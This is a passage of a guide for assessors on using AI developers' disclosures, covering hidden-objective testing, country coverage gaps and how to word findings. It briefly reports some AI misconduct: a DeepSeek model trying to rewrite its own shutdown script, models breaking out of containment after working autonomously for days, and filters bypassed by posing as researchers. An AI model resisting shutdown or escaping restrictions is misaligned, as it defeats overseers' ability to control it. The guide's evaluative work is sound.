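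The July incident is stronger evidence on the question from February, when OpenAI argued that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need misalignment safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy. The models in the incident reportedly worked on their own for days, so OpenAI could hardly use the same argument for them. OpenAI has since changed its practice. In a later statement on critical cyber capabilities, it writes that it monitors for misalignment whenever Astra is used as an agent, including during training and evaluation. None of this shows that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February.

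Incidents can't serve as a routine check, because outsiders see only those that a company discloses or a victim notices. A company that has disclosed three incidents may just monitor its models better than a company with no known incidents, which may have been careful or lucky, or may not have disclosed the incidents it had.

### Can tests of behavior support the claims?

Some claims may be impossible to verify with any of these checks. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests of a model's behavior cannot establish that it has no hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective whenever someone tests it produces the same test results as a model without one, so running more tests of the same kind would not distinguish them.

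They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't support the inference from result to claim. A fragile claim can still be true. They don't object to behavioral tests for narrower questions, such as whether a model has a certain ability or is biased against a certain group.

Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws and other governance documents with the access that independent testers normally get. They put SB 53 in their worst category because its claims about catastrophic risk seem to presume evidence from inside the model that outsiders can't obtain. That rating depends partly on their judgment of what the law presumes. SB 53 requires companies to publish what they assessed and found, and a company can do that honestly without proving that its model has no hidden objectives.

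The best reply is that safety doesn't always require such proof. A developer can assume that its model may have hidden objectives and use monitoring and restrictions that would stop it from causing serious harm. Outsiders could then test the restrictions instead of the model's intentions. Seth and Sankarapu answer that this limits the risk only while the restrictions work, and the July incident showed that they can fail. The reply is still good, since engineers can find and repair weak restrictions, but outsiders would need to check the claim that the restrictions work instead of the claim that the model has no hidden objectives.

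Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. In one study they cite, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, the detectors would still raise about ten false alarms for every deceptive response they caught. Seth and Sankarapu admit that such methods could prove fragile too, and propose a voluntary trial in which independent testers try to reproduce the results.

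For now, assessors can word their findings to stay within what behavioral evidence can support. Such evidence can support "Testers found no sign of hidden objectives in these tests", but not "The model has no hidden objectives".

### The three disclosure fallacies

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a different criticism in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. They identify three gaps between what laws on training data promise and what they achieve.

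The specification gap is that laws don't require the information needed to meet their own goals. For example, an assessor can't tell from a general description of a model's training data whether it included a benchmark's questions. The assessor would need to submit a text and get a yes or no answer, which Shen and colleagues call membership access. They found no current policy that requires it.

Nobody makes sure the disclosures are accurate (the enforcement gap). Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosures with American food labels, which many advocates of AI transparency use as a model. In random samples from 1994, the US food regulator found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. California's AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and the likely penalty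 is at most $2,500 per violation. A developer that admits using copyrighted work may face a far more expensive lawsuit, so it has a good financial reason to stay vague. This incentive may also help explain why the European summaries name no crawled websites.

The third is the impact gap between publishing information and changing what developers do or what the public understands. Most people don't read mandatory disclosures, and many who do can't use them.

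Part of this criticism matters less for assessors than for consumers. Assessors can use a summary to correct an assessment even if only a few experts read it and the developer changes nothing. The European rules also avoid some of the problems of AB 2013, because they have a common template, a responsible office and large fines. The AI Accountability Lab found far more summaries in December than in January. It also searched more widely, but deadlines and the prospect of fines probably did make companies publish. However, these pressures haven't made companies fill in the list of domains. The reply is therefore stronger on whether documents will appear than on whether they will contain what an assessor needs.

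Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. They propose giving independent auditors secure access to confidential records, staff and the models' internals, and define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best of current practice. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Even a second-level audit might have helped in February 2026, when the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on how well OpenAI's proxy tests measured autonomy and the public had only OpenAI's own statements about this.

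## Correcting for the countries the documents leave out

American companies wrote most of the documents available so far. An assessor who relies on the documents that European and American laws require will therefore learn far more about OpenAI and Anthropic than about Alibaba or Moonshot. That distorts an international assessment, because Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable models.

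### Counting documents by home country

The table sorts the documents by the developer's home country. The first three rows use the AI Accountability Lab's list from early December 2026, and the fourth uses Zhu's collection of frameworks from 12 developers, plus a new policy from DeepSeek. Nobody keeps a list of transparency reports, so the last row uses the evidence the Future of Life Institute gathered on nine companies' flagship models for its July 2026 AI Safety Index. The table counts Hugging Face and Google DeepMind as American.

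| What is counted | US | Europe | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data summaries | 51 | 18 | 8 | 3 |
| Developers with at least one summary | 12 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Models listed as missing a summary | 33 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Developers with a published safety framework | 9 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Flagship models with published details of tests for biological and chemical risk | 5 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 | None examined |

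American companies wrote 64% of the summaries but make up 43% of the developers that have published one. Microsoft alone accounts for 20 documents, so the number of developers is a better guide to whose models an assessor can read about.

Chinese companies have begun to publish summaries. In August the AI Accountability Lab found only one Chinese provider with a summary, MiniMax. By December it had found four summaries from ByteDance, two from MiniMax, and one each from DeepSeek and Tencent. The Chinese summaries are not clearly worse than the American ones. All four of ByteDance's received a C for transparency, the same grade as most of Anthropic's, although DeepSeek's received a D+.

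The list of missing summaries is misleading about China. It includes no Chinese models, so an assessor who calculated coverage by country would get 61% for the United States, 67% for Europe and 100% for China. But Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Moonshot, Xiaomi, Z.ai and StepFun appear on neither of the lab's lists. If each of these seven had one model that needed a summary, Chinese coverage would drop to 8 out of 15, or 53%. The true figure is unknown, because companies must publish summaries only for models on the EU market and nobody has published a count of the Chinese models there. An assessor can report the eight Chinese summaries but should not give a coverage figure for China.

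The documents tilt towards America partly because many of the leading developers are American. To estimate how much of the tilt comes from the laws, an assessor needs a list of developers that doesn't depend on those laws. The Future of Life Institute chose its nine companies mainly by how capable their models were and how much they were investing. Three of the nine are Chinese, compared with four of the 28 developers with a training-data summary and one of the 13 with a framework. The comparison is rough, because the institute also wanted every leading region represented and kept DeepSeek even though it had no model in the top ten at the time. It still suggests that the documents underrepresent China by a wide margin.

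Neither of the AI Accountability Lab's lists includes a developer from South Korea, Japan, India or the United Arab Emirates.

### Reading silence as a lack of safety work

The most obvious mistake is to assume that a company has run no tests because it has published none. The lack of published tests is strong evidence that none were run only if the company would probably have published them.

Suppose an assessor thinks two invented developers, Calder in San Francisco and Yunhe in Hangzhou, each had a 60% chance of testing their newly released models for biological risk, then finds no published results from either. Calder is a large frontier developer under SB 53, so it would probably have published a summary of any such test, say 95% of the time. Finding no summary lowers the chance that Calder ran a test to (0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4), or 7%. Yunhe has no duty to publish. If companies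 like it publish only 20% of the time, the chance that it ran a test drops only to (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4), or 55%. If the assessor wrote that neither company tests its models for biological risk, that would probably be right about Calder and wrong about Yunhe.

Readers could make this mistake with a widely reported figure about Chinese companies. China Economic Review (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for 31 of them, and only nine of those models had one by launch. It acknowledges that the companies could have tested in private. Comparing Chinese and American companies would also require an equivalent figure for American ones. A count of every model that Google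 or Microsoft has released since 2021, including the small and old ones, might give a low percentage too.

A search for published frameworks would miss Z.ai's safety work. The company had no published framework in late 2025, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index singled it out as the only company that let outside evaluators publish their results without censorship. Z.ai had answered the institute's survey, which asks about outside testing. The newsletter AI Safety in China has since reported on a new safety department at ByteDance and a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

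An assessor can conclude more from a missing document when the company had promised to publish it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, as Z.ai was then called, among the companies that had agreed to the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework by late 2025. An assessor can fairly report that these companies had not kept their promise, but not that they had done no testing. The log should therefore record whether each missing document was required by law, promised or neither.

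### Reading disclosure as danger

Companies that report more tests will usually report more bad results too, so it is a mistake to treat the company with the most alarming results as the one with the most dangerous models.

Suppose Calder's and Yunhe's models are equally dangerous, and any test of either has a 10% chance of an alarming result. Calder publishes 20 tests and Yunhe publishes two. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one alarming result is 88% for Calder (1 − 0.9²⁰) and 19% for Yunhe (1 − 0.9²). Readers would probably see a warning about Calder's model and none about Yunhe's, simply because Calder published more tests.

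OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts in the summer of 2026. An assessor who counted them by country would find three American companies and no Chinese ones, which is weak evidence that Chinese models are better contained.

Dividing the number of alarming results by the number of published tests helps a little. But two tests are too few for a reliable percentage, and Yunhe may have picked the two that its model passed. It is safer to compare only results from the same test, run on both models by the same outside evaluator.

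The two mistakes don't cancel out. An assessment that makes both will describe a company that publishes no documents as careless but its models as harmless, and both claims may be wrong.

### Model cards and technical reports

Most downloadable models come with a model card on Hugging Face, wherever the developer is based. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models there in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75% had fields about safety. Alibaba's Qwen models made up about a fifth of the sample, and their cards contained fewer safety-related words than those from Meta and Google.

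A word count is a poor measure of safety work. Chae and colleagues found that many cards warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test. They also found that Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen that the cards don't mention, so an assessor who read only the cards would wrongly conclude that there was none. A card is a good place to find the model's version, license and parent model, but the assessor should also search the company's website.

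Chinese companies' technical reports often contain more, especially about capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found no details of risk tests for Z.ai's GLM-5, but the model's technical report gives a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether AI can find vulnerabilities in real software. Z.ai presented this as an ordinary benchmark score, while Anthropic used the same test in its assessment of Claude's cyber risks. An assessor can cite Z.ai's score as evidence of what the model can do, but not as evidence that Z.ai considered the risk.

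### DeepSeek's new policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risk. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sorts unreleased models into three risk tiers. Anthropic's compliance framework covers nearly the same four areas. "Systemic risk" is also the EU AI Act's term, so European rules may have influenced the policy.

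According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the document is a 12-page summary. DeepSeek will approve a model's online service separately from the release of its weights, which matters because a company can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Before releasing the weights, it will compare the model with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones. If the decision depends heavily on that comparison, DeepSeek could release a model next year it would have withheld today, simply because its rivals had moved ahead.

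An assessor can analyze the policy in the same way as an American framework. Because it is voluntary, it probably resembles Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy more than a framework under SB 53, and DeepSeek has had no time to show whether it will follow the policy. DeepSeek also refers to a risk management framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization. That framework is worth reading too, but a search limited to the companies that signed the Seoul commitments would miss it.

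### Outside tests of Chinese models

When a developer releases a model's weights, outsiders can test it without the company's help. CAISI, the US government's testing center, finished assessing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model came out in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the model as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

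If GLM-5.2 is about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, an assessor can use Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 to get a rough idea of what GLM-5.2 can do. The card's results on safeguards don't apply to GLM-5.2, because Z.ai trained it differently and anyone who downloads its weights can try to remove its safeguards.

Test results also depend on whether the model runs with its provider's guardrails. ChinaTechNews reports that Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite its own shutdown script. It tried to 40% of the time without the guardrails and 12% of the time with them. The higher figure is more relevant to people who run the model on their own computers, and the lower one to users of a hosted service with the same guardrails.

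CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, so it would help to compare its results with Chinese ones. The Chinese research institute CAICT has tested many models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests in July 2025 of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and CAICT rated nine of them medium risk. Most of the results CAICT has reported are anonymous, so they can support a claim about Chinese models as a group, but not about Qwen or any other named model.

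Outside tests can show how a model behaves, but not what its developer checked before release. Testers also choose which models to examine, so a company nobody has tested may look safer than DeepSeek for the same reason Yunhe looked safer than Calder.

### South Korea and international reports

Disclosure requirements elsewhere give assessors less evidence than they might hope for. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, but its safety rules for the largest models require developers to report to the science ministry rather than to the public. China's registry of AI services is mostly closed to outsiders.

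The best Korean source may be a voluntary document, version 2.0 of Naver's safety framework, which Naver published in July 2026. Zhu's collection has it in Korean and English. The older version set a goal of evaluating systems every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Naver replaced this with assessments before launch and evaluations afterwards, so an assessor can no longer expect a new evaluation every quarter.

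International reports can help identify people to ask. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent all contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). The report defines frontier AI by capability, with no compute threshold, so its definition doesn't favor the companies that American law covers. But it rates the preparedness of 24 countries rather than individual developers, and it also relies on public information. It isn't wholly independent of other assessments either, since one of its two leaders, Yi Zeng, is also a reviewer for the AI Safety Index, and two people from SaferAI contributed.

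### Credit for obeying Chinese law

The AI Safety Index's reviewers have disagreed about how to judge companies that publish little. In the July 2026 edition, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Others noted that there were no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. Neither observation is much evidence of how these companies treat their staff.

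The panel's treatment of Chinese regulation also changed between editions. In December 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers commended Chinese companies for practices that domestic law requires, such as labeling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. They thought these rules gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western companies on some indicators. In July 2026, the institute wrote that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflected China's regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership". It described leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

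All three companies' scores fell between the editions, DeepSeek's from 1.02 to 0.47. It isn't clear how much of this came from a change of mind about regulation, because two reviewers left the panel and one joined, the evidence changed, and individual grades are confidential.

There is a good case for giving Chinese companies credit for their legal duties. Chinese regulators can fine companies up to 5% of turnover under some national laws, so a legal duty to label content may be more reliable than an American company's voluntary promise to do so. The institute says it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to keep their own promises or to follow draft rules. It adds that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their government expects different things of them.

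One objection is that an assessor can't tell which companies take more care from a rule that applies to all of them. Chinese rules also leave out much of what an assessor of catastrophic risk wants to know. As of June 2026, the institute had found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addressed frontier AI risks.

Assessors should treat legally required practices the same way for American companies as for Chinese ones. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish frameworks and test results, so an assessor who gives Alibaba no credit for obeying the law should also give OpenAI no credit for publishing the legal minimum. For a finding about what companies do, it makes more sense to count a practice whether or not the law requires it, and to note any legal requirement. A company's reason for a practice matters more when an assessor is predicting how the company would handle a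 risk that no law covers.

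## Writing an assessment finding from these documents

A finding is a short statement that answers an assessment's question. People often quote it without the evidence behind it, so its wording has to show how much it relies on developers' own documents. This problem arose in two international assessments in 2026, and assessors can learn from both.

### Developers' documents in the International AI Safety Report

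Bengio and colleagues considered evidence published before December 2025, so the frameworks and system cards they cite predate SB 53. They list the risks, thresholds and safeguards in 12 companies' frameworks as things the companies plan to do. They call the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain because most are recent, little public information exists on whether companies follow them, and there are no standardized outside audits. They also cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. On SB 53 and other new laws, they write only that it is too early to assess the effects in detail.

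The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (November 2025) states that 12 companies "have published" frameworks in 2025. The full report has "published or updated", which is more accurate because some frameworks are older, such as Anthropic's, which dates from 2023.

Readers will find it harder to see where the report relies on system cards. Bengio and colleagues mark a source with an asterisk if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors work for one. The table sorts the sources in their section on biological and chemical risks.

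| Kind of source | Number |
|---|---|
| System cards and model cards | 8 |
| Companies' announcements of their frameworks | 2 |
| Companies' statements about their safeguards | 2 |
| Other sources with an asterisk, mostly research papers | 6 |
| Sources without an asterisk | 63 |
| Total | 81 |

The 12 documents in the first three rows make up 15% of the sources but about a quarter of the citations. The most cited source in the section is the system card that covers Claude Opus 4, which Bengio and colleagues cite eight times. The asterisks also don't mark all industry involvement, since two of the 63 unmarked sources come from the Frontier Model Forum, which Bengio and colleagues describe as an AI industry consortium.

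Some of the section's main claims rest on developers' documents alone. One is that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their new models would help novices develop weapons. System cards are good evidence for this, since the claim is about what companies did and the reasons they gave. Bengio and colleagues also keep the double negative in "could not rule out". Changing it to "found" would overstate the evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic both said they lacked definitive evidence that their models had reached the dangerous level.

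Another example is a chart in which the best models approach or pass experts on tests related to biological and chemical weapons. All its data come from four cards by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Bengio and colleagues describe "a recently published real-world uplift study" without saying in the text that their only source is Anthropic's system card for its own models. A reader has to look up the reference number to learn that. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without AI. In this one, AI without safeguards substantially helped people with harmless stand-ins for the steps of acquiring a biological weapon, compared with the internet alone. Earlier studies had found small effects or none, so this result changes the overall evidence, and the sentence should have named Anthropic. Bengio and colleagues do add that larger studies are needed to confirm such results.

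Because the report has more than 1,200 references, an asterisk is a reasonable compromise for background facts, but it isn't enough for a result that a whole paragraph depends on.

### What the UN panel used

In its first assessment, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that leading developers have begun restricting models that exceed certain risk thresholds, and that the developers define these thresholds themselves, without external verification. The panel acknowledges "some legally mandated disclosures" but writes that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Under SB 53, developers still largely choose which test data to share with government experts.

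For capabilities, the panel uses a chart of the best published benchmark scores, based on data from the research organization Epoch AI. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. A database like this saves a lot of work, but an assessor should still check who ran the test behind each important score, because it may have been the developer.

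In its September brief on the Hugging Face breach, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI separates what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do later. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, and it does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This is a good way to report an unknown because it doesn't push the reader towards either conclusion.

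The press release for the brief is less cautious and includes the statement that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Journalists are more likely to quote that than the careful passage. An assessor should write the press version together with the finding and hold both to the same standard.

Agreement between the two assessments would be weaker confirmation than it may seem, because Yoshua Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the UN panel, and two of the first report's senior advisers also sit on the panel. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies also reviewed the first report, although its writers had full discretion over the content.

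The two also define loss of control differently. Bengio and colleagues use the term only if regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The panel's brief requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The Hugging Face breach, which people did stop, falls outside the first definition but might fit the second.

### A procedure for wording a finding

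Most overstated findings come from a vague question or from a step that nobody wrote down. An assessor can avoid both by working in this order:

1. Write the question in one sentence, including the developers, models and dates it covers. Define any term that the sources use differently.
2. Decide whether a commitment, a description or a result could answer it. If none could, say so and stop.
3. Note the coverage of the models or developers in the question.
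4. Look for independent evidence, and note whether it supports the same claim or only a similar one.
5. Write down each step from the documents to the answer. Choose wording no stronger than the weakest step allows.

A finding that depends on several claims can be no more certain than the least certain of them, and it may be less certain. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that a system card describes the right version of a model, 90% sure that the company reported the result accurately, and 70% sure that the test measures the danger in question. The chance that all three are true is at most 70%. It is about 60% if the three are independent (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70), and it could be as low as 55% (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.70 − 2). Confidence in this range might justify "probably" but not "almost certainly".

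The choice of verb matters as much as the choice of probability words such as "likely". An assessor who has only a company's own document can write that the company "promises", "describes" or "reports" something, but needs evidence from someone other than the company to use "shows" or "confirms".

### Three questions about biological misuse

The table applies the procedure to three questions that sound similar but need very different evidence.

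| Question | What could answer it | Coverage | Independent evidence | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do developers say they test for biological misuse? | Descriptions and results in system cards | Flagship models of nine developers | Hardly needed | A document may have escaped the search |
| Are models becoming more dangerous in this respect? | Results from several years | Mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Outside tests of virology skills | From test scores to real danger |
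| Do the safeguards work? | Results of attempts to get past them | A few models | Outside tests before release | From refusals in a test to misuse prevented |

**Do developers say they test for biological misuse?** Developers' documents are the best possible evidence of what developers say, even if some of them exaggerate. Of the 12 frameworks that Bengio and colleagues summarize, 11 list biological weapons or threats among the risks they cover, and Cohere's is the exception. But system cards are better evidence that a company says it has run a test. The evidence that the Future of Life Institute gathered for its July 2026 index covers nine companies, which is enough for a firm answer:

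> By July 2026, five of nine leading AI developers had published details of tests for biological and chemical risks on their flagship models. All five are American. The Future of Life Institute found no such details from the other four, three Chinese companies and one European.

The wording "found no such details" leaves open the possibility that the other four test in private. DeepSeek's December policy covers biological risk but is not a test result, so it doesn't change the count.

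**Are models becoming more dangerous in this respect?** To answer this, an assessor has to separate what models can do from how likely an attack is. The documents contain a good deal about capabilities, including the chart of rising scores and OpenAI's ratings, but an assessor who used only the ratings would be misled. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biological and chemical risk in August 2025 and gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November 2026. The level covers a wide range, so a model can improve a great deal without leaving it.

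Outside tests also suggest strong abilities. One group found that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols, and GPT-6.2 Astra later scored far above the expert baseline on SecureBio's virology test. An assessor can't use these two results to calculate an improvement, because the first is the share of experts beaten and the second is the share of questions answered correctly.

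The documents contain much less about the likelihood of an attack. An attacker still needs equipment, regulated materials and practical skill, and experts disagree about how much these barriers matter. Researchers can't easily test the question directly either, since a realistic study might break national security laws or weapons treaties. The answer is therefore only partial:

> By 2025, leading American models were scoring higher on tests related to biological weapons, though most of the evidence comes from their developers. In outside tests, two models answered virology questions better than typical experts. How much this has raised the chance of an attack is unknown.

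An editor may want to cut "mostly according to their developers". Without it, readers would assume that outsiders had measured the trend.

**Do the safeguards work?** System cards describe safeguards and give some refusal rates. The best recent evidence is SecureBio's DNA-screening test, in which GPT-6.2 Astra with its full production safeguards refused every request. This is a good result, but it covers only one task. If the test had 100 requests (an invented number), the result would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

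Bengio and colleagues also report that researchers have bypassed earlier models' filters by claiming to do legitimate research or by using alternative terms. Both results can be true, since a model may refuse every plain request and still answer a disguised one.

To judge whether safeguards prevent misuse, an assessor would need to know how many people tried, how many succeeded, and what they would have achieved without AI. A developer may know part of the first number, but its system card is unlikely to include it. The lack of a known attack doesn't help much, because biological attacks are rare anyway. Models with downloadable weights need a separate answer, since users can remove their safeguards. What remains is a narrow finding:

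> In one outside test before release, GPT-6.2 Astra with its full safeguards refused every request to help dangerous DNA orders evade screening, but published documents do not establish how well its safeguards stop determined users.

Shortening this to "the safeguards performed well in testing" would turn one task, one model and one tester into a general claim.

### Missing documents, redactions and unconfirmed results

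A sentence about a missing document should repeat the main details of its log entry. For Calder, the invented San Francisco developer, it could read:

> A search of Calder's website, the model's repository and the wider web on 5 December 2026 found no transparency report for the model, although SB 53 appears to require one.

"Appears to" is necessary if outsiders can't tell whether the model exceeded the law's compute threshold. Any claim about Calder's testing should go in a separate sentence with its own evidence.

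Redactions are harder to interpret in biology than in most fields. Bengio and colleagues note that evaluators sometimes withhold results on biological and chemical risk entirely because they are sensitive, so a redaction is only weak evidence of bad news. But a company can usually publish a conclusion without the dangerous details. The assessor should therefore report which of the two is missing:

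> Calder reports that the model stayed below its threshold for biological risk. Calder redacted the test methods, citing public safety, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

If Calder had also redacted the conclusion, the assessor should report the result as unknown and not count the model among those that passed.

For a developer's unconfirmed result, the sentence needs the company's name, the conditions of the test and a plain statement of who ran it. The uplift result in the International AI Safety Report could have read:

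> Anthropic tested its own AI without safeguards and reported in 2025 that the AI gave people substantially more help than the internet alone with harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of acquiring a biological weapon.

An assessor should add "unconfirmed" only after looking for confirmation, and should give the date of that search. If an outside test contradicts the company's result, the assessor should report both results in the same sentence, because a reader who quotes the first probably won't look for the second.
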